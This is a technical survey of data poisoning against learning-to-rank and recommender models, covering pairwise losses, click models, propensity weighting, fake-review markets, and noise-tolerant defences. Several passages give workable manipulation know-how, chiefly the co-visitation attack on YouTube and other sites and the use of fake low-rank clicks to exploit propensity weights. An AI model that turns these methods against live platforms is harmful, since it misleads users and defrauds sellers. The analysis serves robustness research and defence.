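# Robustness of learning-to-rank recommender models to manipulated training feedback

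## How ranking models learn from judgements, ratings and clicks

Learning to rank means training a model to put items in order. Search engines use these models to order web pages for a query, and shops and video services use them to order products or films for a user. The trained model, or ranker, gives each candidate item a score, and the system shows the items from highest score to lowest.

A ranker learns to score items from feedback that people provide. Paid judges grade search results, customers rate what they bought, and users click on some results and pass over others. Much of this training feedback comes from people the operator does not know, so someone who wants a product to rank higher can falsify the feedback instead of improving the product. Data poisoning means adding false training data, or altering true data, so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. The damage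 it can do depends on the kind of feedback and on how the ranker turns that feedback into scores.

### From grades to scores

Search engines used to rank pages with hand-written formulas. One of them, BM25, scores a page largely by how often the query's words occur in it. *Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge Overview* (Chapelle and Chang, 2011) describes the approach that replaced these formulas. The training data consist of queries, each with some graded documents, for example from 0 (bad) to 4 (perfect). A feature vector describes each query-document pair with a list of numbers, such as the number of query words in the title, the number of pages that link to the document and the number of slashes in its address. The learning algorithm looks for a function f from feature vectors to scores that gives documents with higher grades higher scores.

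Most algorithms do this in small steps along a gradient, which requires a loss, a quantity that falls as the order improves and changes smoothly with the scores. The measures that search companies use to judge a ranking are unsuitable because they stay constant when the scores shift a little, then jump when two documents change places. Researchers therefore minimise a substitute, and Chapelle and Chang sort these substitutes into three families.

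A pointwise loss compares each score with that document's own grade, as in ordinary regression. A pairwise loss looks only at differences between scores. For every two documents i and j under the same query, where i has the higher grade l, it adds a term that is small if i's score is well above j's. RankNet, a neural ranker from 2005, uses the logistic form:

$$L=\sum_{q}\;\sum_{i,j:\;l_i>l_j}\log\left(1+e^{-(f(x_i)-f(x_j))}\right)$$

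A pair contributes 0.69 to the loss if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the better document leads by 2 points, and 2.13 if it trails by 2 points. Ranking SVM, another common pairwise method, replaces the logarithm with max(0, 1 − t), where t is the better document's score minus the other's. A listwise loss is computed over all of a query's documents at once. Some listwise methods, such as ListNet, do not use the final quality measure during training, while SoftRank optimises a smoothed version of it.

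The choice of loss matters for poisoning because it determines how many terms of the loss one false label affects. Under a pointwise loss, a wrong grade alters one term. Under a pairwise loss, moving a document from grade 0 to grade 4 changes its relation to every other document in that query. It now ranks above the documents graded 0 to 3, which it used to tie with or rank below, and it ties with the other 4s instead of ranking below them. In a query with 24 documents, the average in Yahoo's data, one false grade changes 23 relations. This does not by itself make pairwise rankers more fragile, since each correct label also affects many pairs.

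### nDCG, the usual measure of a ranked list

The quality measure in most experiments on search rankers is nDCG@k, the normalised discounted cumulative gain of the first k results. It starts from a sum over positions. A document with grade g contributes a gain of 2^g − 1, divided by a discount that grows with its position r:

$$\mathrm{DCG@}k=\sum_{r=1}^{k}\frac{2^{g_r}-1}{\log_2(r+1)}$$

Dividing by the DCG of the best possible order gives nDCG, a number between 0 and 1.

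Four documents with grades 3, 2, 1 and 0 have gains of 7, 3, 1 and 0, and the discounts for the four positions are 1, 1.58, 2 and 2.32. In the ideal order, the discounted gains sum to 7 + 1.89 + 0.5 + 0 = 9.39. If an attacker moves the grade-0 document to the top and the other three slide down one place, the sum becomes 0 + 4.42 + 1.5 + 0.43 = 6.35. nDCG drops from 1 to 0.68, although the ranker still orders the three useful documents correctly. Swapping the last two documents of the ideal order would lower nDCG by less than 1%, so the harm from one misplaced item depends mostly on where it lands.

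### The public data sets

Most researchers can't experiment on a working search engine, so they test attacks and defences on a few public datasets. Microsoft (2010) released MSLR-WEB30K, with more than 30,000 queries, and MSLR-WEB10K, a random sample of 10,000 of them. The relevance grades in both come from a retired set of labels for its search engine, Bing. Yahoo released two datasets the same year, one from the United States and a smaller one from an Asian country. Another large dataset, from the search engine Istella, has 10,454,629 query-document pairs, according to the catalogue of the machine-learning library TensorFlow. *Introducing LETOR 4.0 Datasets* (Qin and Liu, 2013) describes MQ2007, an older and much smaller dataset that combines a collection of about 25 million web pages with queries from TREC, a series of public evaluations of search systems.

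| Data set | Queries | Documents per query | Features | Grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSLR-WEB30K | over 30,000 | about 120 | 136 | 0 to 4 |
| MSLR-WEB10K | 10,000 | about 120 | 136 | 0 to 4 |
| Yahoo (both sets) | 36,251 | 24 | 700 | 0 to 4 |
| Istella | about 33,000 | 315 | 220 | 0 to 4 |
| MQ2007 | about 1,700 | 41 | 46 | 0 to 2 |

The WEB30K and MQ2007 averages come from samples drawn in *Joint Upper & Lower Bound Normalization for IR Evaluation* (2022). The Istella figures come from *Learning from User Interactions with Rankings* (2020), which gives a slightly higher WEB30K average of 125. These datasets are old but still used as benchmarks. Gregoriadis, de Vos and colleagues (2026) ran the experiments in *Efficient and Robust Online Learning to Rank in Decentralized Systems* on WEB30K, Yahoo, Istella and MQ2007.

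Each row of such a file describes one query-document pair, listing the grade, a query identifier, then the feature values. To falsify a judgement, an experimenter changes the integer at the start of a row. For Yahoo's data, the company pooled the top five results from several ranking systems, and professional editors then graded them under written guidelines. In the American set, only 1.67% of the judged documents are graded perfect and 3.88% excellent, while half are graded fair. Under nDCG's gain formula, the documents with those top two grades, about one in eighteen, account for 31% of the total gain in the set before any discount for position, so a small number of labels has a lot of influence on what counts as a good ranking.

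Results on the smallest datasets call for some caution. Chapelle and Chang describe a method that beat plain regression by 15.8% in nDCG@10 on small TREC collections but gave no improvement on a company's own web search data. An attack shown to work only on MQ2007 may likewise fail on other data.

These files also include user behaviour among their features. The last three of Microsoft's 136 features are two click counts and the average dwell time, which is how long users spend on a page. Yahoo's features include the probability that users click on a document or skip it. So even a ranker whose labels all come from editors uses click data as input. But none of the files has a log of individual clicks that a ranker could learn from, so experiments that use these files to study false clicks have to simulate the honest clicks too.

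### Recommenders: users and items instead of queries and documents

A recommender has no query. Its data form a large table with a row for every user and a column for every item, and nearly all the cells are empty. A filled cell may hold a rating, such as four stars, but more often it records only that the user clicked on, watched or bought the item.

*BPR* (Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues, 2012) shows how to learn from this second kind of data, which contains no negative answers. An empty cell may mean that the user dislikes the item or has never seen it. Fitting a model to a table with 1 in the filled cells and 0 in all the others causes a problem, because the zeros include the items that the recommender must later rank. A model flexible enough to fit the table perfectly would give all of those items the same score.

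Their method, Bayesian Personalized Ranking, learns from pairs. If user u has interacted with item i and not with item j, the method assumes that u prefers i to j. It makes no assumption about two items that u has both seen, or two that u has never seen. Training minimises

$$-\sum_{(u,i,j)}\ln\sigma(\hat{x}_{ui}-\hat{x}_{uj})+\lambda\lVert\Theta\rVert^2$$

where x̂ is the predicted score of an item for a user, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns a score difference into a probability, and the last term keeps the model's parameters Θ small. Since −ln σ(t) is the same thing as log(1 + e^(−t)), this is the pairwise logistic loss again, with users in the place of queries. *Debiased Explainable Pairwise Ranking from Implicit Feedback* (2021) credits pairwise training with better top-N lists (the N items that a recommender shows to a user) than pointwise training gives.

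The scores usually come from matrix factorisation, which learns from the table a short vector of numbers w for every user and a short vector h for every item. The score is their inner product, the sum of w times h over all entries. In the search files, the documents instead have fixed features, and the ranker learns one function for all queries. This difference matters to an attacker because a fake user, an account the attacker controls, cannot change a real user's history and can affect that user's scores only by shifting the item vectors.

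A single false interaction can also add thousands of training pairs. In a shop with 10,000 items, a user with 20 purchases yields 20 × 9,980 = 199,600 pairs. A false twenty-first purchase adds 9,979 pairs in which the new item is preferred. The training algorithm of Rendle and colleagues draws pairs at random from the full set, so an item that appears in more histories is the preferred item in more of the draws. Their derivation also assumes that users act independently of one another, which holds reasonably well for real customers but is false when one person controls a hundred accounts.

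### What a click reveals

Many systems learn from clicks because they can collect millions of them for free. But clicks are a poor record of what users want. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, list several problems, the main one being position bias. Users look at the top of a list more than at the bottom, whatever is there, so a mediocre first result collects more clicks than a good tenth one. Treating a click as a preference over the results that the user skipped does not help much, because such preferences can only contradict the displayed order, and a ranker that learns from them tends to reverse it.

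A click model describes how position and relevance together produce clicks. Three of them recur in the work on attacks. Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Stochastic Click Models*, write down two. In the position-based model a user examines position k with a fixed probability χ(k) and, having examined it, clicks on the item a with probability α(a), the attractiveness of the item:

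$$P(\text{click on } a \text{ at } k)=\chi(k)\,\alpha(a)$$

In the cascade model, the user reads from the top, clicks on the first attractive item and leaves. The user reaches position k only if no item above it appealed, which has a probability equal to the product of 1 − α over those items. If every item has an attractiveness of α = 0.5, all users see the first result, half see the second and a quarter see the third. The two models put different limits on which false clicks are believable. Under the cascade model a list can receive at most one click, so a session with two clicks would be obviously forged.

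Experiments on the public data sets mostly use the simplified dynamic Bayesian network model, which relaxes this limit. The user again reads downwards and clicks with a probability that depends on the document's grade. After a click the user either stops, with a probability that also depends on the grade, or reads on. Wang and Zuccon (2023), in *An Analysis of Untargeted Poisoning Attack and Defense Methods*, use three standard types of honest user, with these values for the five-grade data sets:

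| Type of user | Click probability for grades 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Stop probability after that click |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1 | 0 for every grade |
| Navigational | 0.05, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.95 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 |
| Informational | 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 |

The navigational user wants one page. With a grade-4 document at the top, this user clicks and stops with probability 0.95 × 0.9, and so goes on to the second result only 14.5% of the time. Informational users click on nearly everything, including 40% of the worthless documents they see, and continue past a grade-4 document 55% of the time. Their clicks are therefore the noisiest of the three, and false clicks stand out less among them. All of these honest users are simulated, which is a weakness of the evidence on click attacks in general.

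### Weighting clicks by propensity

If the system knows how likely users are to look at each position, it can correct for the bias. The probability that a user examined a given position is the propensity of that position. The correction of Joachims and colleagues counts each click in inverse proportion to it. Over n recorded searches they choose the ranker S that minimises

$$\hat{R}(S)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\sum_{y\ \text{clicked in search}\ i}\frac{\text{rank of } y \text{ under } S}{p_{\text{position where the user saw } y}}$$

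A good ranker puts the clicked documents near the top, where their rank is a small number. Dividing by p corrects for how much less often users examine lower positions. Users examine a relevant document at position 10 with probability p₁₀, and when they do, their click counts 1/p₁₀ times, so on average the document counts once, just like a relevant document at position 1. If p₁₀ is 0.1, each click there counts as much as ten clicks at the top. A false click there gets the same weight, unless the system can tell it from a real one.

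Joachims and colleagues estimated the propensities by experiment. For seven days, they swapped the top result in a live search engine for scientific articles with one at a random position down to the twenty-first. The fall in clicks on the displaced document gave an estimate of how much less people look at the lower position. The lowest propensity was about 0.12, so the largest weight was a little over 8. A ranker trained with these weights on three weeks of clicks did significantly better than a hand-tuned ranker in a live comparison. In simulations on the Yahoo data, a ranker trained without the weights hardly improved as the number of clicks grew, because its error came from bias, which more biased data does not remove.

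The same paper also tests the method on noisy clicks, where users click by mistake on irrelevant documents they have examined. The weighted ranker kept its advantage over the unweighted one even when 59.8% of all clicks fell on irrelevant documents. The proof that the method tolerates this noise assumes that every document attracts mistaken clicks at the same rate. These clicks then add that rate times the sum of all the ranks to the expected loss. The ranks of m documents always add up to 1 + 2 + … + m, so the mistakes add the same constant for every ranker and cannot change which one is best. An attacker's clicks are concentrated on one item, so the loss they add depends on where each ranker places that item, and the proof does not cover this case.

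### Training once, or learning while in use

Everything so far describes training on stored data. An operator collects judgements, ratings or clicks, fits a ranker to them and deploys it. An attacker must add false data to the store before training begins and cannot influence that ranker afterwards.

An online ranker learns while people use it. In each round it shows a list of K items out of L candidates, receives the clicks and updates itself before the next list. It also has to show some items that it does not yet rate highly, to find out whether users like them. *To Model or to Intervene* (2019) compares the two ways of dealing with position bias: estimating it afterwards from the log, as with the propensity weights, and intervening in what users see. Showing weaker items loses clicks, and this loss is usually measured as regret, the number of clicks the ranker is expected to lose over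 time compared with always showing the best list.

Much of the work on online search rankers uses Pairwise Differentiable Gradient Descent, which Gregoriadis and colleagues explain. The ranker turns its scores into probabilities and samples the list from them, so high-scoring documents usually, but not always, come first. When the user clicks a document, the method treats everything above it and the one document below it as seen, and counts the click as a preference for that document over each unclicked one among these. It weights each preference by P(R*) / (P(R) + P(R*)), where R is the displayed list, R* is the same list with the two documents swapped, and P is the ranker's probability of producing a list. If both orders were equally likely, the weight is one half. If the ranker was almost certain to put the clicked document above the other, the weight is close to zero, because the click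 may be due more to the document's position than to its relevance.

Online learning both helps and hinders an attacker. False clicks immediately affect the next list, which determines what honest users see and can click on. But honest clicks keep coming in, and a ranker that continues to explore may correct itself once the attack stops.

### Edits to documents are a different attack

Much of the work on "robust ranking" studies changes to the documents being ranked rather than to the training data. Website owners have always edited their pages to climb in search results, which leaves the ranker itself unchanged. *Ranking Robustness Under Adversarial Document Manipulations* (Goren, Kurland and colleagues, 2018) formalises this case by fixing the ranking function f, changing a document's feature vector from d to d + v, and considering how small v can be before the document overtakes a rival.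 In ranking competitions between students, stronger regularisation (a heavier penalty on large weights during training) made the rankings more stable. That result takes the trained weights as given, whereas poisoning changes them, so applying it to poisoning would require separate evidence. *Robust Neural Information Retrieval*, a survey by Liu, Zhang and colleagues that appeared in November 2025, likewise covers only models that were trained on clean data and run into problems when in use.

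The two are distinct in principle, but click counts can belong to either. When a ranker uses the number of clicks on a page as a feature, a burst of false clicks raises the page's score without retraining, much as a rewritten title would. Training on a log that contains the same clicks changes the ranker itself, including how it scores pages that nobody clicked on.

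## Who can falsify the feedback, and what has been seen on real platforms

How much damage false feedback can do depends on what the attacker wants, which feedback they can falsify, what they know about the ranker and how much false data they can produce. Assumptions about these four things make up a threat model. A ranker can be called robust only under a particular threat model, since a defence that works against an outsider's hundred fake accounts may fail against ten that belong to an insider.

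### Goals and ways in

In a targeted attack, someone tries to promote or demote particular items, called target items. A seller might promote its own headphones or demote a rival's. An untargeted attack makes the ranking worse for everyone. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) attributes many untargeted attacks to the platform's competitors, who gain when its users get bad recommendations.

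The attacker also needs a way to submit false feedback. For relevance judgements, the obvious attacker is a paid annotator bribed to mark one company's pages as perfect. An annotator has few labels to falsify, but under a pairwise loss each label affects many pairs. Almost anyone with an account can submit false ratings, and a seller can refund customers who leave five stars. Faking clicks often requires only a browser. A click farm uses fake users to click in bulk on whatever product the client names.

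The remaining method of attack is possible only in federated training, where each user's device (a client) trains the ranker on its own data and sends the operator changes to the model instead of the data. A user who controls the device can send any changes, including ones that no real click history would produce. This is called model poisoning, and it takes more technical skill than leaving a false review.

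Demoting a product is easier with ratings than with clicks. A rival can attack a product directly by giving it one-star reviews, but a click has no negative form, so fake users can only avoid clicking on the product or click on the ones around it.

### Knowledge and budget

A click-farm worker does not need to know anything about the ranker, while an insider may know the model and all its training data. Many attackers fall in between, because a recommender's output is public even when its workings are secret. Wang and colleagues note that an attacker without access to the real model can train a substitute and use it to tune the false data.

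In *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems* (2017), Yang and Gong measured how an attacker's knowledge affects attacks on lists such as "People who viewed this also viewed". A site can build these lists by counting how often users visit two items in one session. The attacker repeatedly opens the target item together with another item, the anchor, until the target appears in the anchor's list. An attacker with full knowledge has all the counts and the minimum popularity an item needs before the site will recommend it. An attacker with partial knowledge sees the lists and each item's view count, as on YouTube. On eBay and Amazon, outsiders saw only the lists.

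An attacker who can see only the recommendation lists can still learn by trial and error. The attacker estimates each anchor's popularity from public features, such as its number of reviews, and calculates how many fake visits should be enough to get the target into the list. If the target appears before that point, the estimate was too high and the attacker halves the parameters behind it; if the target doesn't appear, the attacker doubles them.

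Yang and Gong simulated a shop with 100,000 items and gave the attacker 5,000 fake co-visits. They measured exposure, the chance that a random visitor lands on a page whose recommendation list includes the target item. An attacker who saw only the lists gained almost a third as much exposure as one with full knowledge. When the shop published view counts in ranges 2,000 wide instead of exact numbers, an attacker with partial knowledge gained about 40% less exposure.

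The attack budget comes in several currencies. Golrezaei, Manshadi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Product Rankings Robust to Fake Users*, assume that F of the T customers who visit a shop are fake, that the shop cannot tell which, and that the fakes may behave in any way they like. Ghaffari, Sitaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption*, instead limit the total change to the recorded clicks:

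$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_{k\in S(t)}|c_{k,t}|\le C$$

Here S(t) is the list the ranker shows in round t, and c is how much the attacker changes the record for item k. Since only the largest change in each round counts, falsifying every click in a session adds no more to C than falsifying one. When clicks are recorded as 0 or 1, C is therefore roughly the number of false sessions, much like F.

Neither budget is measured in money, and the price of a unit varies greatly. Anonymous page views cost almost nothing. Yang and Gong did not attack lists such as "People also purchased" because they would have had to buy the products. An attack that needs 1% of the data to be false may therefore be cheap on one site and extremely expensive on another.

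### The trade in fake reviews and clicks

The threat depends on whether people sell false feedback, whether platforms train on the kind they sell, and whether it changes rankings. The trade is well documented, at least for reviews. Court findings establish that Google trains on clicks. Measurements of the effect on live rankings are harder to obtain, and those described below date from 2017.

Golrezaei and colleagues cite a 2018 Wall Street Journal report on click farms and a 2019 BuzzFeed report that some Amazon sellers paid "black hat" companies $10,000 a month for top positions. Ghaffari and colleagues call manipulation by bots and click farms pervasive but do not measure it.

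Lawsuits provide firmer evidence about reviews. According to City AM's *Amazon launches legal action against ‘fake review brokers’*, the middlemen who sell reviews advertised packages for between $50 and $6,999. Clients could get a set number of positive reviews to promote a product, or negative reviews to demote a competitor's. Amazon's *Second joint lawsuit with Better Business Bureau targets fake review brokers* describes a July 2025 case involving a website that sold both "Five Star Amazon Verified Reviews" and fake negative reviews of competitors.

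In 2025, Amazon and the travel site Tripadvisor also sued the operators of an Italian site who allegedly reimbursed people for products in exchange for five-star reviews. Such reviewers are real people with purchases on record, which makes their false ratings harder to recognise than those from a script. Amazon says it took legal action against 115 brokers over two years, and that its lawsuits led more than 40 brokers and related websites to stop trading in 2024. Amazon (2024) reports that it and Google filed parallel lawsuits over the site Bigboostup.com.

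A new US Federal Trade Commission rule allows fines of up to $51,744 per fake review, according to Seller Bites, a newsletter for online sellers that is not a strong source on law.

Amazon reports that it blocked over 200 million suspected fake reviews in 2022, more than 250 million in 2023 and more than 275 million in 2024. For 2025, its *Ensuring Customers Have a Trustworthy Reviews Experience* gives no figure more precise than "hundreds of millions". The rise from 2022 to 2024 could mean more fraud, better detection or a filter that wrongly blocks more genuine reviews.

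The effect of poisoning depends on how many false reviews get through, which can't be inferred from the number blocked. Amazon claims that over 99% of the products its customers view have only authentic reviews, but it can only count the fakes it recognises, and it has an interest in reporting a high figure. Even if the claim is right, fraud could be concentrated in the remaining products, since a seller who buys reviews needs them on one product.

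### What Google trains on

Companies rarely publish what goes into their rankers. The best public account of a current ranker comes from the US antitrust case against Google, in which engineers and executives testified under oath. The *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of the US District Court for the District of Columbia describes several parts of Google's search system that learn from users.

One of them, Navboost, records which results people click for which queries. A witness called it "just a giant table". Google trains it on 13 months of queries and clicks from users worldwide, as much data as Microsoft's search engine Bing receives in over 17 years. A larger log called Glue also covers everything else on the results page, such as images and maps, and records what users do there, including how long they hover over an item. RankEmbed, a neural ranker, learns from a share of 70 days of search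 logs and from human raters' scores. Google built it with a hundredth of the data that earlier ranking models needed, and it helped most with rare queries.

So two of the four ways to falsify feedback, through clicks and paid judgements, can affect the training data of the world's dominant search engine. Google does not dispute that it trains on user data. *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026) covers a filing for Google's appeal in which its head of search, Elizabeth Reid, objected to having to hand over such data. Search Engine Journal summarises her declaration as confirming that user data goes into both Glue and RankEmbed. It is less clear how much the final ranking depends on this data. A trial exhibit published by the US Department of Justice describes the number of Google's ranking signals affected by user data as "difficult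 to quantify".

These findings concern competition and don't measure how many false clicks get past Google's filters, but they suggest that false clicks would matter most for rare queries. A few thousand false clicks would be a negligible share of 13 months of worldwide clicks on a popular query, while ten a month would make up half the clicks recorded for a query with ten real clicks a month. Because the window is 13 months, a false click that gets past the filters could stay in the data for over a year.

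The court also ordered Google to give qualified competitors the data behind Glue and RankEmbed, excluding the raters' scores. If competitors train on this data, their rankers will also learn from any false clicks that remain in it. In May 2026, the judge refused to suspend the judgment during the appeal. Sharing was then still months away, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026).

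The link between reviews and rank is less well documented for shops. Amazon says the Italian scheme aimed to boost "visibility in search results", but this does not show how much weight its search ranker gives to star ratings.

### A test on live websites

Yang and Gong went beyond simulation and attacked YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. Their attack works because of how these sites appear to choose related items. For YouTube, they take from Google's own description a similarity score for items i and j:

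$$s_{ij}=\frac{w_{ij}}{w_i\,w_j}$$

where w_ij is the number of sessions in which users visited both items and w_i and w_j are the items' total views. The site shows the items with the highest similarity to the one on screen.

Suppose the last video in an anchor's list has 2,000 views and shares 40 sessions with the anchor. The anchor's own views affect all its candidates equally, so the ratio to beat is 40/2,000, or 0.02. A target with 500 views that has never shared a session with the anchor needs 11 fake co-visits, the smallest m for which m/(500 + m) exceeds 0.02. A target with 5,000 views would need 103. Dividing by popularity keeps famous videos from filling every list, but it also means that obscure videos need few fake co-visits to get onto one, provided they meet the site's minimum number of views.

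The attacker chooses the set of anchors that brings the most exposure within the budget. In the simulations, this worked far better than picking anchors at random or starting with the most popular ones, whose lists are hard to enter.

For the live test, Yang and Gong used one computer and a VPN subscription, at about $10 a month, with more than 100 servers around the world. They chose 40 target items per site, half to promote and half to demote, spent about a week estimating what they didn't know, and then attacked for three weeks. On YouTube they made about 2,400 fake co-visits every 12 hours, roughly 100,000 in all, and played each video for about three minutes to make the site more likely to count the view. The lists changed after a delay of one to two days.

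By the end, each promoted video appeared in the lists of more than 200 other videos on average. The attack succeeded on over half of the anchors Yang and Gong selected. Demotion also worked but took more fake visits, because an attacker can't delete real visits. To push a video off a list, the attacker has to raise the videos ranked just below it until they all overtake it.

The other sites were harder to manipulate. eBay favoured visits from registered users, so Yang and Gong opened ten fake accounts by hand. A smaller fraction of their attempts succeeded there than on YouTube. On Yelp, a promoted restaurant entered the recommendation lists of more than 20 other restaurants on average, but some entries never moved, perhaps because their owners had paid for the position. On LinkedIn, where they used five real users' accounts, a target gained about 15 appearances.

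They also tried to change personal recommendations on YouTube, using 25 accounts of their own as victims to avoid affecting real users. They chose anchors from the videos and channels that each account had liked or subscribed to. The more fake co-visits they made, the more of these accounts received the target video as a recommendation.

This is good evidence that false visits got past the filters of large companies and changed what those companies recommended, but it does not show how many people saw the promoted videos. Each promoted video's anchors had more than 600,000 views in total, but those views came before the lists changed, and Yang and Gong did not report how many people clicked on the promoted videos as a result.

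The figures also do not carry over to current systems, which may filter visits differently and choose items by other means. A co-visitation recommender is also much simpler than rankers that learn weights or item vectors from data. It stores counts and divides them, so an attacker can calculate the effect of a fake visit in advance. Amazon showed lists based on views only for products with fewer than about five recent purchases, and switched to lists based on purchases above that number. The attack therefore reached a panel on the pages of Amazon's slowest-selling products. It was not tested on the top positions for which some sellers reportedly paid $10,000 a month.

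## False labels and false clicks in stored training data

The effect of a false judgement or click in a ranker's training data depends on the loss function, the other records for the same query, and whether the false records have something in common. The simplest case is a ranker trained only once, on stored data. Worked examples without a named source are the author's own calculations, not published results.

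### How hard a flipped pair pulls

Let s be the score of the document with the better label minus the score of the other. Training under the pairwise logistic loss changes s in proportion to the steepness of the loss, which is

$$\left|\frac{d}{ds}\log(1+e^{-s})\right|=\frac{1}{1+e^{s}}$$

Suppose the ranker already scores document A 2 points above document B. An honest record, which lists A as better, has s = 2 and pushes the two scores further apart with a strength of 0.12. A flipped record, which lists B as better, has s = −2 and pulls them together with a strength of 0.88. Under this loss, pairs that the ranker appears to get wrong have a stronger effect than pairs it gets right, so at this gap one flipped record cancels more than seven honest ones.

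This is less alarming than it looks, because a flipped pair pulls less as the gap closes. Training settles where the two sides balance. If a share f of the records about A and B are false, the balance is

$$\frac{1-f}{1+e^{s}}=\frac{f}{1+e^{-s}}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad s=\ln\frac{1-f}{f}$$

| Share of flipped records | Best score gap between A and B |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4.60 |
| 10% | 2.20 |
| 25% | 1.10 |
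| 40% | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | −0.41 |

False records shrink the gap between A's and B's scores, but A stays above B until they outnumber the true ones. A smaller gap can still matter if the system adds other signals to the score, such as how recent a page is, because these may then decide the order.

The need for a majority protects common queries much better than rare ones. Disagreement among honest users also helps the attacker. If 60% of 10,000 honest records favour A and the rest favour B, an attacker needs just over 2,000 false records to put B ahead. With 10 honest records split the same way, three false ones are enough.

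Files of graded judgements such as MSLR-WEB30K lack even this protection. Each document has one grade per query, so A and B form a single pair, and a false grade can reverse the only record of their order. The ranker still has some protection because it learns one function of the features for all queries, so honest labels on similar documents in other queries can counteract a false label. This protection weakens as the ranker becomes freer to fit individual queries.

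### Why it matters which records are false

The threshold of one half holds for two documents whose scores the ranker can set freely. When documents share weights, a much smaller fraction of false records can be enough. For example, a ranker might score each document as w·x, where x is its only feature. In each of ten honest pairs, x is 1 higher for the better document, which favours a positive w. The attacker adds one false pair in which x is 20 lower for the document labelled better.

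At w = 0, each pair pushes w with a strength equal to half its difference in x. The honest pairs push w up with a total strength of 5, and the false pair pushes it down with a strength of 10. Training ends with w at about −0.05, so the ranker orders all ten honest pairs wrongly, although only one pair in eleven is false. An operator can limit this by trimming extreme feature values. Decision trees only check whether a feature is above or below a threshold, so this form of the attack does not work on them.

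False records also do more harm when their errors are consistent. If a query has 2 relevant documents and 98 irrelevant ones, and each label has a 10% chance of being flipped, the training data contain on average 159 pairs in the right order, 2 reversed pairs, and 856 pairs in which one irrelevant document ranks above another only because of a flipped label. More than four-fifths of the pairs are therefore meaningless. But over many queries the wrongly promoted documents have no feature in common, so their effects on the model largely cancel.

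An attacker could instead choose ten irrelevant documents from sites with the same unusual address format and mark them as relevant. This creates about as many false pairs as flipping ten labels at random, but every false pair now favors documents with that format. If the ranker can detect the format, it learns to rank such documents higher in all queries, including those the attacker never touched. An experiment that flips labels at random cannot measure this effect, however many labels it flips.

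### Fake clicks under propensity weights

Correcting for position bias creates a weakness specific to click logs. If the propensity of each position is 1 divided by its rank, one click at rank 10 counts as much as ten clicks at rank 1.

Honest users look at the tenth result only one time in ten, so the weight counts each click there ten times. A fake user can click it every time. An attacker who clicks a worthless document at rank 10 in 100 fake sessions therefore makes it appear as relevant as a document that satisfied the user in every one of 1,000 searches. At rank 1, the same effect would take 1,000 fake sessions.

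The attack therefore needs the fewest false clicks for items that start low, whose owners have the most reason to promote them. If the operator retrains from time to time and the item climbs, each further false click adds less credit, since a click at rank 2 counts as only two clicks.

An operator can respond by clipping the weights. The system replaces each propensity p with the larger of p and a fixed floor τ, so that no click counts more than 1/τ times. With a floor of 0.2, the 100 fake clicks count as 500 instead of 1,000. The same reduction applies to 100 honest clicks on a good document at rank 10, while documents at ranks 1 to 5 keep their full credit. Clipping thus restores some of the position bias that the weights were meant to remove, which puts good documents that the old ranker placed too low at a disadvantage. A floor of 1 turns the correction off. In the search engine that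 Joachims and colleagues studied, a floor of 0.2 would cut the largest weight from just over 8 to 5.

An attacker can also target the propensities. Joachims and colleagues estimated them by swapping results for real users, but *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation* (2018) describes the Dual Learning Algorithm, which needs no such experiment because it learns the ranker and the propensities together from the same click log. Fake clicks at low ranks, spread over many queries, would make users seem to look further down the page than they do. The estimated propensities at those ranks would rise, and the weights on clicks there, including honest ones, would fall. This would help an attacker keep the current top results in place. But the estimate pools clicks from all queries, so shifting it would take far more fake clicks than promoting one document.

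### Losses that tolerate noise

Another reply is to change the loss so that a flipped pair no longer pulls harder than an honest one. Haddad (2022), in *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise*, works out when this is possible. The analysis has two grades, relevant and irrelevant, and each label is correct with probability γ, whatever the document's features and whatever the query. Haddad calls a loss order-preserving if, for any two rankers f and g,

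$$\tilde{L}(f)-\tilde{L}(g)=(2\gamma-1)\,\bigl(L(f)-L(g)\bigr)$$

where L is the expected loss on clean labels and L̃ the expected loss on noisy ones. As long as more than half the labels are correct, the ranker that is better on the noisy data is then also better on the clean data.

A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(s) + ℓ(−s) is the same for every s. Flipping a label then replaces ℓ(s) with a constant minus ℓ(s), so noise only shifts and rescales the total loss. RankNet's logistic loss is not symmetric, since the sum is 1.39 at s = 0 and 10 at s = 10. Haddad counts the hinge loss used by Ranking SVM as symmetric, but its sum is constant only when s is between −1 and 1.

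Haddad proves RankNet's failure with a ranker that orders everything perfectly and has very large score gaps. If 10% of the pairs are flipped and every gap is 20, its average loss is 2.0, which is worse than the 0.69 of a ranker that gives all documents the same score. But training can also find a ranker with the same perfect order and gaps of 2.2, which has a loss of only 0.33, so the proof doesn't show that training will favor one that scores all documents equally. This may be why the ordinary losses did better in Haddad's experiments than the theory alone suggests.

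The proposed replacement for the RankNet loss is 1 − σ(s), where σ is the same function as in Bayesian Personalized Ranking. At a score gap of 2, honest and flipped pairs both have a gradient of magnitude 0.105, whereas under the RankNet loss the flipped pair's gradient is about seven times as large as the honest pair's. The model still learns the wrong order if most of the labels for a pair are false.

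However, the loss is no longer convex, so it can have dips where training gets stuck. In the one-feature example above, the best w under the new loss is large and positive, which puts all ten honest pairs in the right order and does not fit the false one. But training that starts from w = 0 still moves the wrong way, because the false pair's gradient outweighs that of the honest pairs there, and it stops in a shallow dip where w is just below zero.

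Haddad tested both kinds of loss with linear rankers on synthetic data, posts from internet message boards, MQ2007 and the related MQ2008, with 0% to 49% of the labels flipped at random. The symmetric version of RankNet tended to do best at high noise, while the ordinary losses did about as well at low noise. A symmetric version of the pointwise logistic loss did substantially worse than the others on MQ2007 and MQ2008 at every noise level, including zero, perhaps because it was harder to optimise.

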